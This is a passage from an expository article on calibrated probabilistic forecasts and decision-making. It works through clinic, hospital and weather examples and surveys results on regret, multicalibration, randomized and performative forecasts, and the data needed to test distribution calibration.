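This also helps a clinic choose between models. Clinic B could run the base-rate forecaster and the sorted forecaster on its own undiagnosed images and compute average losses of 1.20 and 0.87, respectively. Both forecasters are calibrated, so these are the losses it would incur, and it should buy the sorted forecaster. Suppose a gentler treatment then becomes available that reduces the loss from 4 to 2 when the lesion is benign. Clinic B can work out the treatment's benefit without running a trial by changing that number in its loss table, which gives a new average loss of 0.53.

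Comparing models by their computed losses can mislead when forecasts are miscalibrated. The overconfident forecaster sorts the lesions into the same groups as the sorted forecaster, but forecasts 0.8 for a group where the frequency is 0.5. Both clinics treat that group under either model, so the two models lead to the same decisions and losses. But for the overconfident model, clinic A computes a loss of 0.37 and incurs 0.47, and clinic B computes 0.47 and incurs 0.87. A buyer who compared computed losses would pick the overconfident model and then incur a larger loss than computed.

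The guarantees also let an organization separate forecasting from decision-making. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes an organization in which one team makes forecasts and another optimizes decisions. If the forecasts are calibrated, the decision team can treat them as probabilities and solve its own problem without keeping up with the latest statistical methods. One of the paper's examples is lending, where a calibrated bankruptcy forecast can go straight into a simple rule for whether to extend more credit to a customer.

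### Why every loss function requires distribution calibration

Zhao and colleagues prove that a forecaster is distribution calibrated if and only if the loss computed from its forecasts is correct for every loss function and every decision rule, so no weaker condition can guarantee this.

To prove the "only if" direction of calibration, that correct losses require it, it is enough to find one decision-maker who would notice any error. Let this decision-maker's action be to repeat the forecast, so that there is a separate action for each forecast. Write $c(y)$ for the frequency of class $y$ among the cases with forecast $F$. For each forecast, set the loss to $B$ for the classes that occur more often than forecast and to $-B$ for the others. Among the cases with this forecast, the incurred loss minus the computed loss is

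$$\sum_y \ell(y,F)\,\bigl(c(y)-f(y)\bigr) = B\sum_y |c(y)-f(y)|.$$

No term on the right is negative, so errors cannot cancel between classes or between forecasts. The average gap is zero only if $c$ equals $f$ for every forecast, except possibly on a set of forecasts with total probability zero. No loss function with values between $-B$ and $B$ produces a larger gap.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that no regret implies calibration. Their proof uses a single decision, in which the decision-maker reports a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and loses $(a-y)^2$. The best response to a forecast $p$ is to report $p$, while the best rule based on the forecast is to report $c$, the frequency of $y=1$ when the forecast is $p$. The difference in average loss is $\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]$, which is zero only if the forecaster is calibrated.

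This difference is the calibration term of the Brier score. For other decisions too, the regret from trusting the forecasts equals the calibration term of the scoring rule derived from the decision-maker's loss function, because the best rule that uses only the forecast is the best response to the frequencies $C$. With more than two classes, any strictly proper score can therefore replace the squared loss in the proof.

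For a particular loss function, either guarantee can hold without the other. With the overconfident forecaster, for example, the clinics have a loss-estimation gap but no regret.

Derr and colleagues distinguish loss estimation from another purpose of calibration, making forecasts that come true. Distribution calibration would serve both. In the Wisconsin school system, pupils in the high-risk category graduate less often than the others, so in that sense the category comes true. But the authorities cannot work out from this how much they will lose by putting pupils in the wrong category. Several loss functions are compatible with the same three categories, and the predictions may give the correct loss for one and the wrong loss for another.

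### Decisions that weaker calibration supports

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues also matches confidence calibration and class-wise calibration to the decisions for which they give correct losses.

Confidence calibration suits decisions about whether to name a class or abstain. The loss is 0 for naming the correct class, 1 for naming a wrong one, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. The best response is to name the most likely class if its probability exceeds $1-\beta$. For example, if referring a patient to a specialist has a loss of 0.3, a doctor should name a disease only if its probability is above 0.7.

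The doctor's computed loss is correct under confidence calibration, because a top class with probability $p$ is wrong a fraction $1-p$ of the time. Conversely, if the computed loss is correct for every $\beta$, the top class must be right as often as forecast among all cases above any cutoff, and therefore at each probability.

Even for this decision, the no-regret guarantee compares the best response only with rules that would be best responses for some other $\beta$, which means rules with other cutoffs on the top probability. The earlier forecaster issues (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for every case when the true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If the loss from abstaining is 0.7, the best response is to name class 1. The computed and incurred losses are both 0.6, so there is no loss-estimation gap, but the decision-maker still has regret because always naming class 2 would give a loss of only 0.5.

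Class-wise calibration suits decisions that depend on the probability of a single class. Suppose a clinic has to treat a lesion as melanoma, rule melanoma out, or refer the patient. A false alarm has a loss of 2, a missed melanoma a loss of 10, and a referral a loss of 1. The best response is to treat the lesion as melanoma if the probability of melanoma is above 0.5, rule melanoma out if it is below 0.1, and refer the patient in between. The losses and thresholds don't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other six diseases, so the computed loss is correct if the melanoma probabilities are calibrated.

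Again, the best response may fail to use information in the forecast's other entries. In the four-class counterexample, forecasts B, C and D all give class 1 a probability of 0.2, but its frequencies are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. A clinic that can only treat or wait, and loses 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a missed case of class 1, should treat when the probability of class 1 is above 0.3. It therefore leaves all three groups untreated, and its average loss is 1.4 per patient, as it expected. But treating the patients with forecast D would reduce their average loss from 2.8 to 1.8, and the clinic could identify them by their high probability of class 4.

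A decision that depends on two classes together, such as whether to prescribe the drug that works only against diseases 1 and 3, falls outside both families. A doctor who prescribes this drug whenever its forecast chance of working exceeds one half expects to make the wrong choice for 40 percent of patients, but does so for only 35 percent. Weaker calibration can also mislead a decision-maker when outcomes are real-valued, and there the actual loss can be far higher than the computed one.

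### Reserving hospital beds

In the earlier hospital example, the forecasts are quantile calibrated but wrong. Patients with the 0–10 forecast stay 0 to 5 days, and those with the 10–20 forecast stay 15 to 20. Suppose reserving a bed for a patient costs the hospital 6, and the hospital loses 10 if a patient without a reserved bed stays more than 15 days.

The 0–10 forecast gives a stay above 15 days zero probability, so the hospital reserves no beds for patients with that forecast. The 10–20 forecast gives such a stay a probability of one half. Not reserving a bed then has an expected loss of 5, compared with 6 for reserving one, so the best response is not to reserve beds for these patients either. In fact, all of these patients stay longer than 15 days.

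| Average loss per patient | Forecast 0–10 | Forecast 10–20 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed, no beds reserved | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Incurred, no beds reserved | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Incurred, beds reserved for the 10–20 group | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Both guarantees fail. The hospital loses twice what it computed. It would have lost only 3 by reserving a bed for everyone with the 10–20 forecast, which requires no information beyond the forecasts.

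Distribution recalibration replaces each forecast with the distribution of the stays that followed it, so the two forecasts become "uniform on 0 to 5 days" and "uniform on 15 to 20 days". The forecast probability of a long stay is now 1 for the second group, so the best response is to reserve a bed for each of these patients. The computed and incurred losses are both 3.

Quantile calibration does support some decisions. Suppose a planner promises each bed to a new patient starting at the 0.8-quantile of the current patient's forecast, and pays a fixed penalty for each overstay. The planner expects 20 percent of patients to overstay, and under quantile calibration 20 percent do. The total penalty is therefore as expected, although patients with the 10–20 forecast account for all of it.

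Marginal calibration alone is no safer. In the other version of the example, each group's stays follow the other group's forecast. If each reserve bed adds 4 to the loss, the best response to the forecasts is to reserve beds for the patients with the 10–20 forecast, who never need one. The hospital expects an average loss of 2 but incurs 4.5.

The first version also shows why it matters which alternative rules a no-regret guarantee covers. An older result concerns "swap regret", the amount a decision-maker could have saved by replacing one action with another everywhere it was taken. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit Foster and Vohra with observing that a forecaster is calibrated exactly when every decision-maker who trusts it has no swap regret. The hospital's best response takes the same action for all patients, and switching to reserving a bed for all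 of them would cost 6 instead of 5, so its swap regret is zero. Yet it loses 2 more per patient than the best rule based on the forecasts. Checking one decision-maker's swap regret can therefore miss an error that a different use of the same forecasts would reveal.

### Approximately calibrated forecasts

Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, but if the errors are small and the losses are bounded, both guarantees hold approximately. Measure the error by

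$$D = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac12\sum_y |c(y)-f(y)|\Bigr].$$

For each forecast, the half-sum is the total variation distance between the forecast and the outcome frequencies, or the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of classes. If all losses lie between 0 and $B$, the computed and incurred losses of any rule differ by at most $BD$. (This is half the multiple in the proof above, where the losses ranged from $-B$ to $B$.)

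The bound on regret follows by comparing the best response with any other rule $\delta$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{incurred loss of } \delta_\ell &\le \text{computed loss of } \delta_\ell + BD\\
&\le \text{computed loss of } \delta + BD\\
&\le \text{incurred loss of } \delta + 2BD.
\end{aligned}$$

The factor of 2 appears because the forecasts may make the best response look better than it is and the alternative look worse. For clinic B, whose losses go up to 6, an error of $D = 0.02$ means a loss-estimation gap of at most 0.12 per patient and a regret of at most 0.24.

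For yes-or-no outcomes, $D$ is the average absolute difference between the forecast probability and the event's frequency, known as the expected calibration error. Hu and Wu trace the regret bound of twice this error to earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues. Regret can equal this bound. Suppose every forecast is 0.5 and the event happens 55 percent of the time, so the error is 0.05. A decision-maker who wins 1 for guessing the outcome correctly is indifferent between the two guesses and may guess "no" every time. That guess is right 45 percent of the time instead of 55, so the regret is 0.10, twice the error.

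The regret is often much smaller, because an error changes the decision only if the forecast and the frequency are on opposite sides of the decision-maker's threshold. In an example from Hu and Wu, half of the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, while the corresponding frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. The calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the probability of rain exceeds one half has no regret, because they would make the same choices using the frequencies.

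Gopalan and Hu give an example in which the regret is small for every decision-maker. The forecasts are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. Few forecasts are close enough to any given threshold for the error to change the decision, so no decision-maker with losses between 0 and 1 has a regret above 0.003. Loss estimates can still be wrong by the full 0.05, because someone who loses 1 whenever the event happens, whatever they do, overestimates their average loss by that amount. For yes-or-no outcomes, the largest regret among all decision-makers with losses between 0 and 1 lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error.

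No such bound exists if losses can be arbitrarily large. If a forecaster gives zero probability to an event that happens once in a thousand cases, a user whose loss is the forecast's log loss has an infinite average loss, even if the calibration error is small.

### Moving the threshold

A decision-maker who suspects that forecasts are miscalibrated can allow for the error when acting on them. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) study the choice of whether to treat a patient when the decision-maker knows only an upper bound on the calibration error. They look for the treatment threshold that minimizes the worst-case regret, relative to the best threshold in hindsight, over all populations and forecasters within that bound.

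Let $t$ be the threshold that would be right for calibrated forecasts, and suppose that each forecast may differ from the corresponding frequency by up to $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ below one half, the new threshold is

$$\hat t = \begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } t \le \alpha/2,\\
2t-\alpha & \text{if } \alpha/2 \le t \le \alpha,\\
t & \text{if } \alpha \le t \le 1-\alpha,\\
2t-(1-\alpha) & \text{if } 1-\alpha \le t \le 1-\alpha/2,\\
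1 & \text{if } t \ge 1-\alpha/2.
\end{cases}$$

Thresholds in the middle do not move, but those near 0 or 1 move towards the nearer end, because true risks cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1 and so forecasts near either end can be further off in one direction than in the other. Suppose missing a case is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, so that $t = 0.05$, and the forecasts may be off by up to 0.06. A patient with a forecast just below 0.05 could have a true risk of almost 0.11, almost 0.06 above the threshold, while a patient with a forecast just above 0.05 could have a risk of zero, only 0.05 below it. Leaving the threshold at 0.05 therefore risks more regret from withholding treatment than from giving it.

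The formula lowers the threshold to 0.04. The risk could then be as high as 0.10 just below the threshold and as low as zero just above it. Both risks are 0.05 away from the level at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so the two possible regrets are equal. If the forecasts may be off by 0.1 or more, the threshold falls to zero and the rule is to treat everyone.

When the limit applies to the average error instead of to each forecast, the threshold moves further, because the rule must allow for a large error among a few patients. For $t < \alpha$ the threshold becomes $1+\alpha-\alpha/t$, or the lowest possible forecast if that is larger. With $t = 0.05$, an average error of about 0.053 is enough to bring it down to that minimum.

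These adjustments matter most when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Rothblum and Yona consider a treatment that does 99 times as much harm when it is unnecessary as it does good when it is necessary, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 99 percent. Suppose the forecaster issues a risk of 1 for everyone but the true risk is 0.95, an error of five percentage points. A decision-maker who trusts the forecast will treat everyone. If a necessary treatment has a benefit of 1, the average benefit per patient is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, compared with zero for treating nobody.

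Rothblum and Yona tested the thresholds on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, using a logistic regression to predict death within six months. When they trained the model on a small part of the data, the adjusted thresholds gave better decisions on average than the usual ones. With more training data, assuming a large calibration error made the decisions too cautious and reduced their benefit. The version based on the largest error of any forecast also often did harm. The few patients with high forecasts had large measured errors, and the rule applied the same caution to everyone else.

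The adjustment helped most with a subgroup of patients who had suffered from a lack of oxygen. The model did not take the lack of oxygen into account, and its forecasts were much worse calibrated for these patients than for the others. At some of the usual thresholds, using the model for them was worse than treating either everyone or no one. Thresholds adjusted for an average error of 0.2 effectively eliminated this harm.

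## What the promise leaves out: individuals, private information and changed conditions

Both guarantees hold on average over the cases that share a forecast, so a forecast can still be badly wrong for a particular patient. The sorted forecaster gives a third of the lesions a probability of 0.5, and half of those are malignant. Suppose half of the lesions in this group have an irregular border, a feature the model does not use. Of the irregular lesions, 90 percent are malignant, compared with 10 percent of the smooth ones. Clinic B treats the whole group, and its computed and incurred losses are both 2.0 per patient. But its average loss on the smooth lesions is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while waiting would have lost 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. With forecasts of 0.9 for the irregular lesions and 0.1 for the smooth ones, the clinic would have treated only the irregular lesions, and its average loss in the group would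 have been 0.5 instead of 2.0.

The guarantees also assume that the user knows nothing about the case beyond the forecast, and that the relationship between forecasts and outcomes has not changed since the calibration check. Both assumptions often fail.

### Why nobody can certify a forecast for one patient

Individual calibration would fix the problem with the smooth lesions, but no method can guarantee it from finite data without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for prediction intervals. Its example is a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as "by 10–15 mmHg", and wants 95 percent of these statements to be true. The doctor can achieve this on average over all patients and still be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the statements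 to older patients are right more than 95 percent of the time.

If intervals must have 95 percent coverage for each possible patient, whatever the distribution of the data, their expected length is infinite at almost every input that individually has zero probability.

1. If inputs vary continuously, the new patient's exact input does not appear in the data.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in a tiny region around this input, where the outcome takes some extreme value. If the region is small enough, the data almost certainly contain no case from it.
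3. The method then receives the same data in both worlds and issues the same interval, so the interval has to cover the extreme value too.
4. The extreme value could be anything, so no interval of limited length is safe.

The range between the 2.5 and 97.5 percent quantiles of an individually calibrated forecast would be such an interval, so no method can guarantee useful individually calibrated forecasts either. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats the impossibility as settled and describes newer methods that relax the requirement or add assumptions about the data.

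Testing a finished forecaster on finite data can't, on its own, establish that it is calibrated for each individual. In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove that if a forecaster ever passes such a test, there is another distribution of the data on which it is badly miscalibrated but passes at least as often. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes would rule out this other distribution, but Zhao and colleagues note that such assumptions are usually hard to verify and help less as the number of input variables grows.

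Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude solution is to give everyone 99.5 percent intervals. Even if all the misses fall in one group that makes up a tenth of the population, the intervals miss only 5 percent of its members. They prove that no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution, so the intervals have to be much wider than they would for 95 percent coverage of the population as a whole.

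### Calibration within chosen groups

Better results are possible if the guarantee covers only a limited family of groups, such as men under 25, or patients similar to the one in the surgery. Barber and colleagues adapt a standard method that sets an interval's width from a model's errors on held-out data. Their version calculates the width needed for each group containing the patient and uses the largest. The intervals are close to the best of their type if the family of groups is simple relative to the amount of data.

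Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to probabilities. For yes-or-no outcomes, it requires

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid p,\, X \in G) = p$$

for every forecast $p$ and every group $G$ in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so one patient may count as a woman, as a person over 60 and as someone with an irregular lesion. If the collection includes the irregular lesions, the sorted forecaster fails, because 90 percent of the irregular lesions with a forecast of 0.5 are malignant.

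In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) writes the condition more generally as $\mathbb{E}[c(X,p)(Y-p)] = 0$ for every function $c$ in some set. If the set contains only the constant function 1, the average forecast has to match the overall frequency. If it contains every bounded function, the forecast has to be right for each input. The choice of set therefore determines how close the guarantee comes to individual calibration.

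A simple way to achieve multicalibration is to find a group and a forecast value where the observed frequency differs from the forecast, change the forecast there to that frequency, and repeat. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of cases it affects times the square of the change. For example, moving the irregular lesions from 0.5 to 0.9 affects a sixth of all cases and lowers the score by 0.16/6, or about 0.027. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections of any given size is limited.

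Checking calibration within groups can take a lot of data. Suppose a group contains 1 percent of patients, and one in twenty of its members gets a particular forecast. Only one patient in 2,000 then counts towards the check for that group and forecast, so collecting 100 such cases, enough for a standard error of about 0.05, takes 200,000 labelled patients. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who has written blog posts on calibration and decisions, doubts that multicalibration is realistic when there are many possible labels or input variables. Hullman also notes that some researchers in medical risk prediction consider calibration for every combination of patient characteristics utopian. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance, using features available to the model.

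### Randomized forecasts

Zhao, Ma and Ermon avoid choosing groups by letting the forecaster randomize. It receives the input $x$ and a random number $r$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and returns a distribution $F_{x,r}$ for a real-valued outcome $Y$. For each input, $F_{x,r}(Y)$ has to be uniform between 0 and 1, as in quantile calibration, but the probability is now taken over both $r$ and $Y$.

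Checking this condition directly would take many outcomes for the same input. The paper therefore trains the forecaster to meet a stricter condition, $F_{x,r}(y) = r$, which can be checked with a single outcome. If a patient stayed six days and the random number $r$ was 0.9, the forecast should have put a probability of 0.9 on a stay of at most six days. If this holds for every case, $F_{x,r}(Y)$ is uniform for each input because $r$ is uniform.

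A forecaster can satisfy the condition without being any use. It can put a probability of $r$ on values below every possible outcome and the rest on values above every possible outcome. The training objective therefore includes a second term that rewards sharp forecasts:

$$L = (1-w)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|F_{x_i,r_i}(y_i) - r_i\bigr| \;+\; w \times \text{average log loss}.$$

With $w = 1$ this is ordinary training, and a smaller $w$ puts more weight on calibration.

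In an experiment on predicting crime rates in US communities, a smaller $w$ almost always improved calibration in the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data and in groups defined by features such as racial composition. It also made the forecasts less sharp. Recalibrating after training improved overall calibration, but not calibration in the worst groups.

The paper also simulated a bank that gains 1 from each loan to a qualified customer and loses 3 from each loan to an unqualified one. The bank did worse with the randomized forecasters than with ordinary ones when customers applied at random, but better when they applied strategically to exploit its errors, because the errors no longer consistently favoured the same people.

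This is weaker than the individual calibration that Barber and colleagues showed to be unachievable. Each patient gets only one draw, which can be far from that patient's true distribution. Later work by two of the three researchers behind the paper states that the calibration of a randomized forecast "cannot be interpreted as forecasting correct probabilities".

### Paying for wrong forecasts

That remark comes from *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2020), which proposes compensating people who rely on imperfect forecasts rather than correcting the forecasts. In the paper's example, Alice gains \$10 if a medical product works for her and loses \$2 if it doesn't. The forecast gives it a 50 percent chance of working, so she expects to gain \$4. She offers the forecaster a bet in which she pays \$6 if the product works and receives \$6 if it fails. The bet is fair according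 to the forecast, and it leaves her with \$4 either way.

The same trick works for any loss function when the outcome is yes or no. Let $p$ be the forecast probability that $Y=1$, and let $b = \ell(1,a) - \ell(0,a)$ be the difference that the outcome makes to the loss from action $a$. The user's loss is then $\ell(0,a) + bY$. If the forecaster pays the user $b(Y-p)$, the remaining loss is

$$\ell(0,a) + bY - b(Y-p) = \ell(0,a) + bp,$$

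which is the loss that the user computed from the forecast. The outcome no longer matters, and neither does its true probability.

The forecaster takes over the risk. If the product actually has a 10 percent chance of working for Alice, the forecaster loses \$4.80 on average from her bet, and people who know that a forecast is wrong can bet against it. The forecaster protects itself by charging a margin on each bet, which it raises after losses and lowers after gains. Zhao and Ermon prove that its average gain or loss per bet then tends to zero, even if customers try to exploit it.

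They tested the idea in a simulation with real flight-delay records, in which an airline forecasts delays and sells insurance against them at odds that match its forecasts. Cautious passengers, who would otherwise have planned for the worst case, bought more tickets. The airline's revenue rose, and so did the combined benefit to the airline and its passengers. The scheme suits flight delays better than the diagnosis of skin lesions, because money can make up for a late arrival more easily than for a missed melanoma, and a bet on a diagnosis can't be settled if the hospital never learns the true answer.

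### Users who know more than the forecast

In an earlier post, Hullman argues that the no-regret guarantee can seem to "border on tautological", because it covers only rules that use the forecast alone, and that it is hard to reconcile with the reasons for giving forecasts to experts. A doctor can talk to the patient and notice things unavailable to the model. If we expected the doctor to add nothing to the forecast, we could automate the decision.

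The sorted forecaster gives some lesions a 0.05 probability of being malignant. Clinic A leaves them all untreated and loses 0.45 per patient, as computed earlier. Suppose the clinic also asks each patient whether the lesion has grown recently. One in ten lesions has grown, and 41 percent of those are malignant, compared with 1 percent of the others. Overall, 5 percent are still malignant, so the forecast is calibrated. But if the clinic treats only the lesions that have grown, it loses an average of 0.59 on each of them and 0.09 on each of the others, which reduces its average loss to 0.14 per patient.

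The clinic could do this because it knew how often lesions with this forecast and this history are malignant. Calibration doesn't supply that number, and guessing it can be risky. Suppose growth instead indicates a lower risk among lesions with a forecast of 0.5. Half of them have grown, and 30 percent of those are malignant, compared with 70 percent of the rest. Clinic B, whose threshold is 0.4, should then treat a lesion that has grown if its forecast is 0.05 but not if its forecast is 0.5. A doctor who assumes that a higher forecast always strengthens the case for treatment would get at least one of these decisions wrong. The example is contrived, but calibration allows it. Hullman cites a demonstration by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez that calibrated predictions may not be enough for a user with extra information to find the best policy.

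None of this shows that experts do better than the model. Hullman calls the belief that they do a "folk belief" and treats whether it is true as a separate question. Hullman also raises an objection that applies even when the expert has nothing to add. Doctors may have to show that a particular decision was not negligent, and calibration is poor evidence for that because two calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities.

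### Several calibrated forecasts

A second forecast is also extra information. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two calibrated weather forecasters and a period divided into three equal parts:

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's forecast of rain | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Expert 2's forecast of rain | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
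| Actual frequency | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Average of the forecasts | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The third row follows from the first two. Expert 2 forecasts 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. Expert 1 forecasts 1/3 in both the first and middle thirds, so the rain frequencies in those two thirds must average 1/3, which means it never rains in the middle third. Someone who prepares for rain whenever its probability exceeds one half will choose wrongly on a third of days if they follow either expert alone, and on two ninths if they use both.

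The last row shows that an average of calibrated forecasts can be uncalibrated. When the average is 1/2, it rains two thirds of the time. According to Guo and colleagues, Ranjan and Gneiting showed that such averages are generally uncalibrated and not sharp enough.

Calibration usually leaves more uncertainty. Suppose each expert forecasts 1/3 or 2/3, and all four combinations are equally common. When the experts disagree, the probability of rain could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3 with both experts still calibrated. Guo and colleagues propose using the rule with the best guaranteed payoff across all the probabilities that calibration allows. A user can find this rule by linear programming. If the experts are exactly calibrated, the guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from the best single expert, but it can be lower than what a user who understood the experts' sources could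 achieve. A user who sees the outcomes can do better by learning which action works for each combination of forecasts.

### When the cases change

A forecaster can lose its calibration even if the disease stays the same. Suppose a new clinic sees fewer irregular lesions, and only a fifth of the lesions with a forecast of 0.5 are irregular. The frequency of malignancy among lesions with that forecast is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. With clinic B's losses, treating is still the best response to the forecast, with a computed loss of 2.0. The actual loss from treating is 2.96, while waiting would lose only 1.56. An individually calibrated forecaster would stay calibrated at the new clinic, because the risk for each type of lesion is the same as before. It would lose its calibration if those risks changed.

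Online methods, which receive each outcome before making the next forecast, can achieve calibration without assuming that the future resembles the past. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024) describe the task as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. They record the errors in a vector $\pi_t$, with one entry for each condition to be checked. For rain forecasts, each entry covers one forecast value $p$, and equals $y_t - p$ on days when the forecast is close to $p$ and zero on other days.

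Let $S_t$ be the sum of these vectors up to day $t$. Its squared length grows according to

$$\|S_t\|^2 = \|S_{t-1}\|^2 + 2\langle S_{t-1}, \pi_t\rangle + \|\pi_t\|^2.$$

The method chooses a forecast that makes the middle term zero or negative, whatever the outcome. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 0.3 and too rarely on days with a forecast of 0.4. A forecast at the right point between them counts partly towards each value, and its two contributions to the middle term roughly cancel whether it rains or not. If $\|\pi_t\|^2$ never exceeds $B$, then $\|S_T\|^2 \le BT$, so the average error $\|S_T\|/T$ is at most $\sqrt{B/T}$, a bound that halves when the number of days quadruples.

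This guarantee extends to distribution calibration in principle, but it takes far more computation. The vector needs entries for every possible forecast, not just for every probability or quantile level. With probabilities in steps of 0.01, there are 101 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no event and about 1.7 billion for seven diseases. For real-valued outcomes, the number grows exponentially as the grid gets finer. Finding a suitable forecast each day is also PPAD-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known efficient algorithm.

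The paper's practical algorithm, ORCA, uses gradient descent to search for a good forecast, without the guarantee of finding one. In tests on wind power and sunspot data, it targeted quantile calibration and the first two moments instead of distribution calibration. It reduced the quantile calibration error of all four forecasting models on both datasets, by 13 to 92 percent. The error of the mean forecast rose by up to about 12 percent in six of the eight cases and fell in the other two.

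Online calibration concerns long-run frequencies, so it can hold even when today's forecast is poor. It also requires observing outcomes, which makes it unsuitable for a hospital that rarely learns the true diagnosis.

### When forecasts change the outcomes

The clinics' decisions can't change whether a lesion is malignant. But a forecast of death within five years influences who gets treated, and treatment can change the outcome. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

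Acting on a forecast can change the outcome so that no fixed forecast is calibrated. Suppose a group of patients has a 30 percent risk of death without treatment and a 10 percent risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose forecast risk is above 20 percent. If the model forecasts a 30 percent risk, the doctors treat these patients and 10 percent die. If the developers recalibrate the model on these results, it forecasts a 10 percent risk, the doctors stop treating, and 30 percent die.

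Randomizing solves the problem in theory. If the forecaster predicts 0.2 for a random half of the patients and slightly more for the other half, doctors treat only the second half. Overall, 20 percent of the patients die, which matches the forecasts. Perdomo proves that such a solution always exists and can be found efficiently, even when outcomes jump at a threshold, as they do here. The method runs an online multicalibration algorithm for $n$ rounds, then picks one of the $n$ resulting prediction rules at random for each new case. With suitable algorithms, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

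In the example, however, half of the patients go without a useful treatment under the calibrated solution. Treating everyone would cut deaths from 20 to 10 percent. Perdomo shows that accuracy can suffer just as badly. In his example, an event happens with probability $p + 0.01$ if the forecast $p$ is at most 0.5, and $p - 0.01$ if it is higher. A mixture of forecasts at 0.5 and slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecast of 0 would make the event almost certain not to happen, and a forecast of 1 would make it almost certain to happen, so either would score 0.01. No other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that the calibrated mixture produced, but a different forecast would have produced different outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result by Oesterheld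 and colleagues, in which a forecast can be correct about its own effects and still have an arbitrarily bad score.

Good accuracy after deployment can therefore be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a medical model can harm a group of patients while still separating high-risk from low-risk patients well. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients predicted to do badly, those patients do worse, and the prediction looks right. The paper also proves that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it has not changed the outcomes. By this standard, the forecast of 0.3 was useful because it led doctors to treat, which changed the outcomes and left the forecast uncalibrated.

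Collecting more data after deployment does not fully solve this problem, because the people in the data may have reacted to the forecasts differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what the behaviour of an app's existing users, who respond to its predictions, reveals about future users. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite. The paper proves limits on the resulting error and finds that the more a model changes the world, the less anyone can learn from the data it has influenced.

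## Measuring distribution calibration and the data it takes

An analyst would check distribution calibration directly by grouping cases that share a forecast and comparing how often each outcome occurred with its forecast probability. But a neural network's forecasts almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every group contains one patient, and one diagnosis isn't enough to confirm or refute a list of probabilities.

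Rounding the forecasts makes the groups larger, but there can be a great many of them. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1 and the probabilities of $k$ classes add up to 1, the number of possible forecasts is $\binom{k+9}{10}$:

| Classes | Possible forecasts in steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 7 | 8,008 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10¹³ |

If forecasts for seven diseases are rounded to tenths and patients are grouped by rounded forecast, a hospital would need about 800,000 diagnoses to get 100 patients in each group, even if every group were equally common. Real forecasters leave most of the groups empty, which reduces the number needed. But rounding also discards information, and a forecast of 0.01 for each of 100 classes can't be sensibly rounded to tenths.

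### How many cases a test needs

A cleverer test might not need groups. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that no test can avoid the problem in general. They measure a forecaster's distance from calibration by the smallest average change to its forecasts, adding up the absolute changes over the classes, that would make it distribution calibrated. The test receives $n$ independent cases, each consisting of a forecast and an outcome. It has to accept every distribution calibrated forecaster with probability at least 2/3, and reject every forecaster at a distance of $\alpha$ or more with probability at least 2/3. If the number of classes $k$ is large enough, any such test needs

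$$n \ge \left(\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)^{(k-1)/2}$$

cases, where $c$ is a fixed constant. The paper does not give its value, so the theorem supplies no number for seven diseases. It does show that the requirement grows exponentially with the number of classes once $\alpha$ is below $c$.

The proof compares two worlds.

1. Choose a large set of forecasts that are well separated from each other and far from certainty. There is room for about $(c/\alpha)^{k-1}$ of them. The forecaster issues each equally often.
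2. In the first world, every patient's outcome is a fresh draw from the forecast, so the forecaster is distribution calibrated.
3. In the second world, a single draw fixes the outcome for each forecast, and all patients with that forecast have the same disease. The forecaster is far from calibrated, because the true frequencies are all 0 or 1.
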